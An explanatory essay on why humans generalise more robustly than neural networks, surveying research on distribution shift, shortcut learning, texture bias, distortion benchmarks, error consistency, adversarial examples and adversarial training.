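# Why humans generalise more robustly than neural networks

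## What it means to generalise, for a network and for a person

To generalise is to apply what one has learned from some cases to new ones. A child who knows cows from a picture book can point one out in a field. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, generalise too. A network trained on thousands of labelled photographs can name the animals in new ones, and networks reached human-level scores on standard tests of object recognition years ago. Yet the same networks can misidentify an object when the background changes, or when someone adds a pattern of noise so faint that a person hardly notices it.

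A learner is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when its input changes in a way that should not matter. A network may be robust to blur but fail when the background changes, so anyone who claims that people are more robust than networks has to specify which changes they mean.

### Training a network and scoring it

A network can be trained to tell cows from camels. Its input is a photograph, represented as a long list of numbers that give the colour values of the pixels. Its output is two probabilities, one for "cow" and one for "camel". The network computes the output through layers of simple arithmetic that depend on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Each setting of the weights is a different classifier, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, and learning means finding a good setting.

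The search uses a score called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a cow, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The training program lowers the loss by gradient descent. It starts from random weights and feeds in a batch of labelled photographs. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and takes the next batch. After enough rounds, the loss on the training photographs can fall close to zero.

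A perfect score on the training photographs is weak evidence that a network has generalised. A lookup table that stored every training photograph with its label would also get a perfect score, but it couldn't classify a new photograph. Researchers therefore split their photographs at random, train the network on one part and test it on the other. In theoretical terms, the empirical error is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong, and the true risk is the probability that it gets a new example from the same source wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. The error on the held-out photographs is an estimate of the true risk.

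By "the same source", theorists mean that every example, in training and in testing, is an independent draw from one probability distribution over pairs of photographs and labels. Papers shorten this assumption to i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. A random split makes it roughly true, though it can still fail by accident. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks older than itself and much worse on newer ones, because test material had leaked into its training data.

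### When the source changes

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of camels show desert, so the network can reduce its training error by sorting green scenes from beige ones. It will also pass the held-out test, because those photographs have the same kinds of backgrounds, but it will misclassify a cow on a sandy beach.

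Real image classifiers can fail to recognise a familiar animal in an unfamiliar place. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) show that a commercial labelling service identified a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence. For one picture of a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". They also trained a network on pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, at ten locations in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures taken on other days at those locations, and on pictures from nine new locations with largely the same species. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the error still more than doubled. The change of background probably explains much of the increase,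 but lighting and camera angle also differ between locations. Human experts supplied the correct labels and sometimes looked at neighbouring frames to identify a difficult animal, so these figures do not show how well a person would do on the same single frames.

Pictures from the training source are in-distribution, and pictures from a different source or recorded under different conditions are out-of-distribution. The standard test uses only in-distribution pictures, and Arjovsky and colleagues point out that randomly splitting the data into training and test sets discards useful information. The creators of MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, shuffled samples from different writers so that the training and test sets had similar mixes. After the shuffle, it is impossible to tell from the data which patterns hold for every writer and which belong to only a few.

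### Features, inductive bias and priors

A feature is any function of the input that a model can use to predict the label. Examples include the outline of a hump, the share of green pixels, and a fine ripple in the pixel values that people can't see. Gradient descent strengthens whichever features lower the loss, and it has no separate signal for which ones the designers intended.

In a toy experiment described in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures perfectly: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended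 rule. People go by shape, but the network went by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects around. Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut, meaning that it works on the usual test but fails where the intended rule would work.

When several rules fit the data equally well, something other than the data has to determine which one is learned. This is called inductive bias. In a network it comes from the architecture, the choice of training data, the loss function and the method of optimisation. A convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position in a picture.

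An inductive bias can rule out some solutions or favour some over others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates both options with curve fitting. One can allow only low-order polynomials, or allow a flexible one of order 15 and add a penalty that rises with the order of each term. The penalised polynomial stays straight if the points lie on a line and bends only as needed to fit them. In Wilson's tests it did as well as or better than both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalised fifteenth-order one, at every amount of data he tried.

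*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes an inductive bias, in probabilistic terms, as a choice of prior over functions, which gives each possible rule a weight before any data arrive. A person's prior is whatever they bring to the task, whether they inherited it or learned it earlier. Someone who sees a camel for the first time already knows a great deal about animals, including that the ground under an animal has little to do with what it is. This makes people hard to compare fairly with a network trained from scratch.

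### Adversarial examples

Networks can also fail on changes designed to fool them, unlike beaches and new camera sites, which arise in ordinary use. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image that a network classified correctly and searched for a small change that would maximise the network's error. They found a "hardly perceptible" change that made the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the dataset, so the failure was not specific to one training run.

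*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs produced by small but intentionally worst-case changes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a mathematical definition, in which a natural input x is altered to x′, the distance ‖x − x′‖ is very small, and the network's answer for x′ is wrong. The two pictures can look identical to a person. A network can therefore label a cow in an ordinary pasture a "camel" without any change of background.

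### Two meanings of "interpolation"

"Interpolation" has two meanings. Many papers on neural networks use it to mean zero error on the training examples, because a curve that passes through every data point is said to interpolate the points. "Exact fit" is a clearer name for this. Interpolation can also mean predicting a case that lies among the known ones, as opposed to extrapolating beyond them. The two are independent. For example, a network that fits its training photographs exactly must still extrapolate when it is given a photograph unlike any of them.

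The second sense is hard to pin down even by itself. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the strict geometric definition, on which a new case counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data. For dots on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them, and after a few dozen dots most new ones land inside it. This changes in higher dimensions. If the points are spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions, a new point will almost surely fall outside the hull unless the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. At 100 dimensions that is already about 11 trillion examples, and even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 colour pixels has 3,072 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that networks in use practically always extrapolate, and that whether a case falls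 inside the hull is a poor guide to whether the network will get it right.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the test should be done in the last hidden layer of a trained network, where each picture is represented as a list of internal values. Most test pictures lay inside the hull there. But other measures of closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better, so the two papers agree that the hull is not a useful guide. The claim that networks "only interpolate" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the space and the measure of closeness.

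### What "humans generalise better" can mean

"Generalisation" means different things in different fields. A 2025 review by Ilievski and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* distinguishes three uses. Generalisation can be a process, such as forming the concept of a cow from examples. It can be the product of that process, which is the concept or the trained model. It can also be the application of that product to new cases, which machine learning researchers measure as accuracy on held-out data. Psychologists have paid more attention to the process, which they divide into abstracting a schema from instances, extending it to further situations, and adapting it to a new context by analogy.

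The review argues that people and networks behave differently on new cases because they use different processes and arrive at different products, with people forming categories and rules and networks forming statistical patterns. This seems a fair description of the behaviour, but it is still only a proposed explanation, and the review concedes that nobody understands human generalisation well enough to copy it.

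Even if one sticks to performance on new cases, the claim that humans generalise better can mean at least four things:

- People tolerate distorted input. They still recognise the cow when the photograph is blurred, noisy or faded, although nobody picked the distortion to mislead them in particular.
- People resist adversarial changes, the tiny alterations that somebody has computed in order to produce a mistake.
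- People use the intended cue, the animal and not the grass. Context does affect them: according to Geirhos and colleagues they react faster when an object appears where they expect it, but their answers suffer much less when the context is missing.
- People learn from few examples. Researchers call this sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

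A network can do well on one of these kinds of generalisation and badly on another. For example, a network that relies on green backgrounds may cope very well with blur, because a blurred pasture is still green. The essayist Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, notes that networks look roughly as sample-efficient as people in some narrow comparisons, while adversarial examples remained unsolved after more than a decade. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever says in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", but the two mostly discuss learning from little data and little supervision, with robustness as a further point. Evidence for one human advantage shouldn't count as evidence for the others without an argument that they share a cause.

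The intended cue adds a complication because people decide what it is. Geirhos and colleagues observe that networks do generalise out-of-distribution, but not in the intended direction. For example, a standard network will confidently label certain abstract patterns "guitar". Since people choose the intended direction, they start with an advantage on this measure that has nothing to do with learning ability. This matters less for a cow on a beach, which is a cow by anyone's standard, than for a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, where the right label depends more on convention.

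### The puzzle and its two halves

Why do networks fail where people do not? That is half of the puzzle. The other half is why networks generalise at all.

The networks discussed here are overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable numbers, or weights, than they need to fit the training examples exactly. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with about 1.6 million weights trained on 50,000 small pictures. It could fit the training set perfectly even after the experimenters replaced every label with a random one, which it could only memorise. With the true labels, it also fitted the training set perfectly, and it then classified most new pictures correctly.

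An old principle, as Ilievski and colleagues paraphrase it, holds that generalisation begins where memorisation ends, so a network that can memorise its training data should not be expected to generalise. Classical theory, as Sterkenburg and colleagues set it out, guarantees a small generalisation gap for every possible source of data only if the set of available classifiers has limited capacity, which is roughly a limited ability to fit arbitrary labels. A network that can fit random labels therefore gets no useful guarantee. It can still generalise without contradicting the theory, but the usual explanation for its success does not apply.

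Wilson thinks the mystery is overstated, because another long-known bound depends on which classifiers are favoured and not on how many are available. Suppose each classifier h carries a prior weight P(h), fixed before the data arrive. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for n training examples,

true risk ≤ empirical error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a prior weight of 2^(−1000), the added term is about 0.08, so a classifier that fits the training set exactly would get at most about 8% of new examples wrong. The bound doesn't depend on how many weights the network has, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if training ends at a solution with a high prior weight. Wilson argues that large networks do tend towards simple, compressible solutions.

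Sterkenburg and colleagues find such appeals to simplicity unsatisfying. Whether an individual classifier counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity in itself to good generalisation. Wilson's bound doesn't quite provide one, since it holds for any prior fixed in advance, including one that favours complicated rules. We still need to explain why the solutions that training favours suit photographs of animals so well.

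Both sides of this dispute assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. A complete answer would therefore explain why the network recognises more cows in pastures, but not why it fails to recognise a cow on a beach. The rule "green means cow" may be very simple, with a high prior weight and an excellent score on held-out photographs, and still fail there.

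## Recognising distorted pictures: people against networks

Tolerance of distorted input is the easiest human advantage to measure, because experimenters can show people and networks the same degraded pictures and count the correct answers. In 2018 people were clearly more accurate. By 2021 the best networks were as accurate as people, and researchers turned to whether people and networks get the same pictures wrong.

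### Twelve ways to degrade a picture

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues tested people and three networks on photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories. More than a hundred of those categories are breeds of dog, which most people would just call "dog". To make the comparison fair, they grouped part of the collection into 16 everyday categories: five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, bottle, knife, oven, clock and keyboard). For the networks, they added up the probabilities of the ImageNet categories within each everyday category and took the everyday category with the largest total as the answer.

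Participants in a laboratory saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. A noise pattern then covered the screen for another 200 milliseconds, and the participants clicked on one of the 16 categories. The short exposure and the noise pattern limit feedback processing in the brain, which the networks lacked because a picture passes through their layers only once. Most of the experiments had five or six participants, and all the experiments together produced 82,880 trials.

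Each of the twelve experiments degraded pictures in a different way. Two changed the colours, either to greyscale or to opposite hues. Others lowered the contrast, blurred the picture (low-pass filtering), kept only the fine detail (high-pass filtering), rotated the picture, or added a random amount to the brightness of every pixel (uniform noise). Two more altered the wave patterns that make up a picture, either by shifting them against one another (phase noise) or by evening out their strengths (power equalisation). The remaining three used eidolons, which displace local detail so that the object seems to dissolve.

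The networks were GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, all convolutional and trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They did about as well as people when only the colours changed. People were slightly better with low contrast, power equalisation and phase noise, and much better with uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and eidolon distortions. As the pictures got worse, people spread their wrong answers fairly evenly over the categories, while the networks' answers were concentrated in a few categories. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture "bottle".

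### Networks trained on one distortion

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the networks failed on noise only because their training pictures had contained none. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-50, from scratch on one kind of degraded picture at a time.

A network trained on clean colour pictures got 96.7% of clean test pictures right, against 88.5% for people. With a medium amount of uniform noise, it fell to 6.2%, which is chance level for 16 categories, while people still managed 45.6%. A copy of the same network trained on uniform noise reached 80.3% on that noise, far above people. But it was at chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and got only 8.1% of clean colour pictures right. Likewise, a copy trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 79.4% on that noise but only 10.2% on uniform noise.

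The pattern held for the other distortions. Each specialist beat people on its own distortion, but did only slightly better than the clean-trained copy on a few others and worse on some. Training on eight distortions at once didn't solve the problem either. Those networks did well on all eight, but scored only 11 to 14% on whichever type of noise the experimenters had left out.

Such networks can recognise objects through heavy noise better than people can, so an inability to do this doesn't explain the human advantage. But the solution they had learned didn't carry over even to a noise that looks much the same to a person. That last comparison is a little tentative, because the experimenters had only informal human comparisons for salt-and-pepper noise. Still, it would be surprising if people did much worse on it, and hardly anyone has practised on either kind of noise.

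### The shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant

The networks may have failed because they relied on something that noise and blur destroy. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with pictures that gave the shape of one object the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures with a technique called style transfer, using only objects and textures that all four networks in the test had recognised correctly. They told participants that there was no right or wrong answer, and their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

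The score excludes answers that match neither cue. Among the rest, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks mostly chose the texture, and their share of shape answers was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The training pictures seem to be largely responsible for the networks' reliance on texture. Texture predicts the label so well in ImageNet that a network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show any overall shape, still puts the correct label among its top five guesses for 70% of the pictures. The experimenters then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. On the repainted pictures, the small-patch network's score dropped to 10%. When shown pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted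 pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original pictures. It was also more accurate than the standard version on every distortion except blur, although it had trained on none of these distortions.

The evidence that attention to shape makes people robust is mixed. Repainting changes a network's preference for shape, but it also exposes the network to a huge variety of odd-looking surfaces, which might help by itself. A preference for shape can also occur without robustness. In a later study by the same group, the more a network had been trained to resist adversarial examples, the more often it chose the shape and the worse it coped with ordinary distortions.

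### Larger training sets

In that later study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues collected human answers on 17 sets of pictures, in 85,120 trials with 90 participants. Twelve sets used the degradations from 2018. The other five were sketches, line drawings made by an edge detector, black silhouettes, pictures repainted in the style of a painting, and the conflict pictures. The researchers also tested 52 networks on all 17 sets.

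The size of the training set mattered most. A standard ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, averaged 55.9% accuracy over the 17 test sets, compared with about 72% for people. The same architecture reached 67.7% after training on 940 million pictures. A vision transformer, a newer design that doesn't depend on convolution, got 73.3% after training on 14 million pictures, and a network called Noisy Student got 82.9% after training on 300 million. The best networks matched or beat people on most of the test sets. People still did better on five: sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, conflict pictures and blur.

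Learning without labels, which is arguably closer to how children learn, helped less than its advocates had hoped. Five of the eight networks trained this way did no better than ordinary ones. The other three, all trained with a method called SimCLR, were unusually good with uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering. The researchers traced this to how SimCLR crops, recolours and blurs its training pictures. Networks trained with labels on pictures altered in the same way did just as well.

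The SimCLR result qualifies the 2018 finding, since those alterations helped against uniform noise even though none of them is uniform noise. Training on some changes can therefore carry over to others, even if training on salt-and-pepper noise does not.

Networks trained on large datasets may recognise distorted pictures better partly because their training data included similar pictures. A collection of hundreds of millions of pictures from the web probably contains many that are grey, faded or badly lit. Geirhos and colleagues concede that for such networks the line between familiar and unfamiliar conditions is blurry, but they think it unlikely that training included many of the stranger distortions, such as eidolons. Exposure therefore probably does not explain all of the improvement.

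### Measuring whether two observers make the same errors

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure for this called error consistency. It starts with the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong. That number is misleading by itself, because two very accurate observers will agree on most pictures whatever their methods. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone. If the observers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors are unrelated, then

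expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and error consistency, written κ (kappa), is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A value of 1 means the two always succeed and fail on the same pictures, and 0 means they do so no more often than expected by chance.

Suppose Ann and Ben each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If Ben gets the 20 pictures Ann gets wrong right and fails on 20 others, they agree only on the 60 pictures they both name correctly, so κ = (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25. If they instead share 12 of their errors, each still with 80% accuracy, they are both wrong on 12 pictures and both right on 72, so κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5.

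On the conflict pictures, Geirhos and colleagues measured an average κ of 0.33 between two people, but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50. Networks agreed with each other far more than people agreed with each other. On line drawings, two networks with quite different designs reached a κ of 0.79.

Shared training data may be the reason. In the 2021 study, ResNet-50 and the differently built VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, had a κ of 0.68 on line drawings. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on the repainted version, had a κ of only 0.10. If networks trained on the same dataset learn the same shortcuts, they should all fail when those shortcuts stop working. The pattern was much weaker on silhouettes, where the same pairs had κ values of 0.71 and 0.67.

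### Current models

The 2021 benchmark is still in use, so older and newer networks can be compared directly. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives recent scores, including those in the last two rows of this table. The other rows are from 2021. CLIP and OpenCLIP are networks trained to match pictures with the text that accompanies them online.

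| Observer | Training pictures | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, more data | 940 million | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | about 2 billion | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| People | – | 0.72 | 0.43 |

Accuracy rose a lot between the first and fifth rows, but error consistency rose only a little. Noisy Student has the highest accuracy in the table and the least human-like errors.

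Large commercial models do better on the silhouettes, the only set with results for them. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini that answer questions about pictures in words, on 80 of the silhouettes. People got about 72% right, and 34 of the models did better. Four of these, all commercial and led by Claude Opus 4.6, were also as consistent with people as two people are with each other (0.49). The other 30 were less consistent. With only 80 pictures the margins of error are wide, and the silhouettes have been public for years, so some models may have been trained on them. Still, a network can apparently be more accurate than people and also tend to get the same pictures wrong.

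However, silhouettes were already a favourable case in 2021, when they were among the five sets on which more accurate networks also made more human-like errors. The other twelve sets showed no such trend. None of these studies tested the newest commercial models on all 17 sets, so it is unclear whether the four leaders would also make human-like errors under noise or high-pass filtering.

Somewhat older models do not make the same errors as people. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted the conditions of the 2021 benchmark by how difficult people found them, and excluded those in which people were guessing, since guessing leaves no human pattern to match. Vision-language models such as CLIP and BLIP made the most human-like errors overall, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Convolutional networks resembled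 people more than transformers did when the distortion was mild but less when it was severe, and their consistency with people fell almost to zero under severe blur or noise.

People and networks also make different kinds of mistakes. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) looked in the 2018 data for imbalanced confusions, such as knives being mistaken for bottles more often than bottles for knives. People had slight imbalances in 71% of category pairs. The networks had imbalances in 54%, but theirs were on average more than three times as large, which fits how often they answered "bottle". Training on distortions shrank the networks' imbalances to human size or below, but they still appeared in fewer pairs than people's did. Part of this may be because these networks made fewer errors, which left fewer pairs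 that could be imbalanced.

A network's training goal also affects the kinds of errors it makes. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture and data fixed and varied only the training goal, from labelling pictures to modelling what pictures look like. Networks trained on a mixture of the two made the most human-like errors.

### Do different errors mean less robustness?

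Networks can make different errors from people without being less robust, although papers on this topic often treat different errors as evidence of lower robustness. Robustness depends on how many answers stay right when the picture changes, while error consistency depends on which ones. Two people who fail on entirely different pictures are equally robust if they fail on the same number. Noisy Student makes errors very unlike people's, but it is more robust than people on average across these 17 sets.

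On this measure, a network can even score as less human because it is more accurate. If a network never errs and a person is right 72% of the time, they agree on 72% of the pictures. The expected agreement is also 1 × 0.72 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.72, so κ is 0. Wolff and colleagues calculated that, for the whole benchmark, the highest possible consistency with people is 0.67, which a network can reach only with an accuracy of about 67%, close to the human level. Above that accuracy, every further gain lowers the limit. This doesn't explain away the low scores in the table, which are well below the limit.

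Different errors also matter because they suggest that the network uses different features from people. If it does, its success on 17 distortions is weaker evidence about an eighteenth than the same success would be in a person. The specialist networks of 2018 are an extreme example, since they beat people on one type of noise and failed badly on another. This is a reason to test the eighteenth distortion, but it doesn't show who will do better on it, and people might be the ones who fail.

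### Is the comparison fair?

The time limit probably lowers people's scores. Geirhos and colleagues point out that participants might have done better with more than 200 milliseconds per picture. They kept the exposure short to compare the networks with a single human glance. That is a reasonable comparison, but a finding that networks match people then applies only to people at a glance. Longer viewing would complicate the comparison in other ways, because participants would move their eyes and start to reason about the picture, and many of their remaining errors would be lapses of attention, which no network could be expected to share.

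People also don't receive the same picture as the network. The optics of the eye and the first stages of visual processing remove fine detail, especially in a brief exposure, whereas the network gets every pixel. Wolff and colleagues slightly blurred the test pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, without changing the network. Its consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, more than halfway to the human figure of 0.43. Its share of shape answers on the conflict pictures rose from 60% to 96% and its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, both matching the results for people.

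The researchers had picked the amount of blur that worked best on this benchmark, which would normally make the result suspect. But a filter based on older, independent measurements of human eyesight at 200 milliseconds did nearly as well, with a consistency of 0.365. So much of what looked like a different strategy, including much of this network's reliance on texture, seems to come from access to detail that people can't see at a glance. This difference in input is little evidence of how people or the network learned.

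Practice is harder to equalise between people and networks. People have spent their lives looking through rain, fog and dirty windows, though they have rarely met phase noise or eidolons. Networks trained on the web have had some practice too. According to Wolff and colleagues, the benchmark draws on ImageNet's training pictures, so a network trained on ImageNet could already have seen the clean original of a picture that was new to a participant. In the silhouette test, 15 of the 45 models were image encoders that can't answer questions, so Athreya and Malladi fitted a simple readout for them on the other 80 silhouettes, while the participants had no such preparation.

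The result can also depend on whether people or a network were used to choose the test pictures. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped or coarsened a photograph step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, human accuracy dropped by 71 percentage points on average, but the algorithms' accuracy dropped by only 14. This looked like a basic difference in how people and machines see, but the pattern reversed when other researchers let a network select the critical crops. The network then showed a fairly large drop and people a small one. In both experiments, the pictures were at the limit of what the people or network used to select them could recognise. The 17 distortion sets may favour people in a similar but milder way, since their makers designed them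 to test networks trained on ImageNet.

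## Learning from pictures with wrong labels: non-robust features

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues fooled neural networks by making tiny changes to pictures. For years afterwards, researchers tended to treat such adversarial examples as malfunctions that would disappear as networks improved. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the changes work because networks rely on faint patterns that do predict the right label in ordinary photographs. Their main evidence is that a network learned to recognise ordinary pictures after training on pictures whose labels nearly all looked wrong to a person.

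### Useful features and robust features

Suppose there are only two classes, with the label y = +1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs. A feature f turns a picture x into a number, which Ilyas and colleagues rescale so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

Here E stands for the average over all pictures from the source. The feature is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ from an allowed set Δ:

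E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature correlates with the label on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can erase or reverse that correlation.

In these experiments, Δ contains every change of length up to ε. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.5. If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.5 evenly over the 3,072 values in a picture, each value moves by about 0.009, or roughly two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. In this section, "robust" means robust to these changes.

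### Why training favours faint features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a small mathematical model to show why a learner would rely on non-robust features. Each example has a label y (+1 or −1), one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1.

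The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But averaging 10,000 of them divides the standard deviation by 100, so the average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A learner trained only for accuracy should use the average rather than the strong feature.

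Now an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. The average then has mean −0.03y, so its sign is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, which would have to move by more than 1 to change sign.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier can avoid the problem. After the attack, a positive example with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an ordinary negative example whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it can only be right about one of them. Ordinary examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it can get at most a fifth of the matching attacked examples right. Its accuracy under attack is then at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general, for a classifier that gets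 a share e of ordinary examples wrong,

accuracy under attack ≤ (0.95 / 0.05) × e = 19e.

More data would not help, because even the most accurate possible classifier depends on the weak features. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(x, y; θ) small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even after the worst allowed change:

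minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

For each batch of pictures, the training program first adjusts the pixels in small steps that raise the loss, shrinking the total change to a picture back to length ε whenever it exceeds that limit. (Ilyas and colleagues used seven steps.) It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, with their original labels. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, this training makes a simple linear classifier stop using the weak features, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

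The same trade-off appears with real pictures. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack at ε = 0.5 from 0% to 70.9%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8%. Adversarial training also takes longer and may need more data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it can improve ordinary accuracy when there are few training pictures, particularly for handwritten digits, but reduces it with larger training sets.

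Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as giving the network a prior. They analysed a simple case with two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of data. An accurate classifier measures distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction, so a tiny change in pixel values can be large in directions where the data hardly vary. Adversarial training does not change the estimated centres of the clouds, but it makes the classifier less sensitive in those directions. People supply the prior by choosing which changes should not matter, and the labels do not contain that information.

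### A training set that makes ordinary training robust

If networks are fragile because their training data contain non-robust features, removing those features should make a network more robust without any change to the training method. Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the non-robust ones by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out.

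They took a training picture, say of a cat, and recorded the values it produced in the robust network's last hidden layer. They then started from another training picture, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same values. They saved the result with the label "cat". The features the robust network uses should now match those of the cat picture. Any other features come from the random starting picture and so have no systematic connection with the label. They repeated this for every training picture to make the "robust set".

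As a control, they built a second set the same way, but with an ordinary network as the filter. They then trained new networks on each set by the ordinary method and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures.

| Training method and pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
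| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Networks trained on the robust set were far more robust than those trained on the control set, although the training method was the same. The effect also held for networks whose architecture differed from the filter's. So the data affect robustness, and neither gradient descent nor a particular architecture fully explains the fragility.

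Training on the robust set still gives much less robustness than adversarial training, and its benefit may be narrower than the table suggests. Ilyas and colleagues tried attacks of up to 2,500 steps without lowering the 48% figure much. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found only limited robustness against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, with a limit on the largest change to any one pixel value instead of on the overall length of the change. That is partly a different test, since the filter network had trained against changes of limited overall length.

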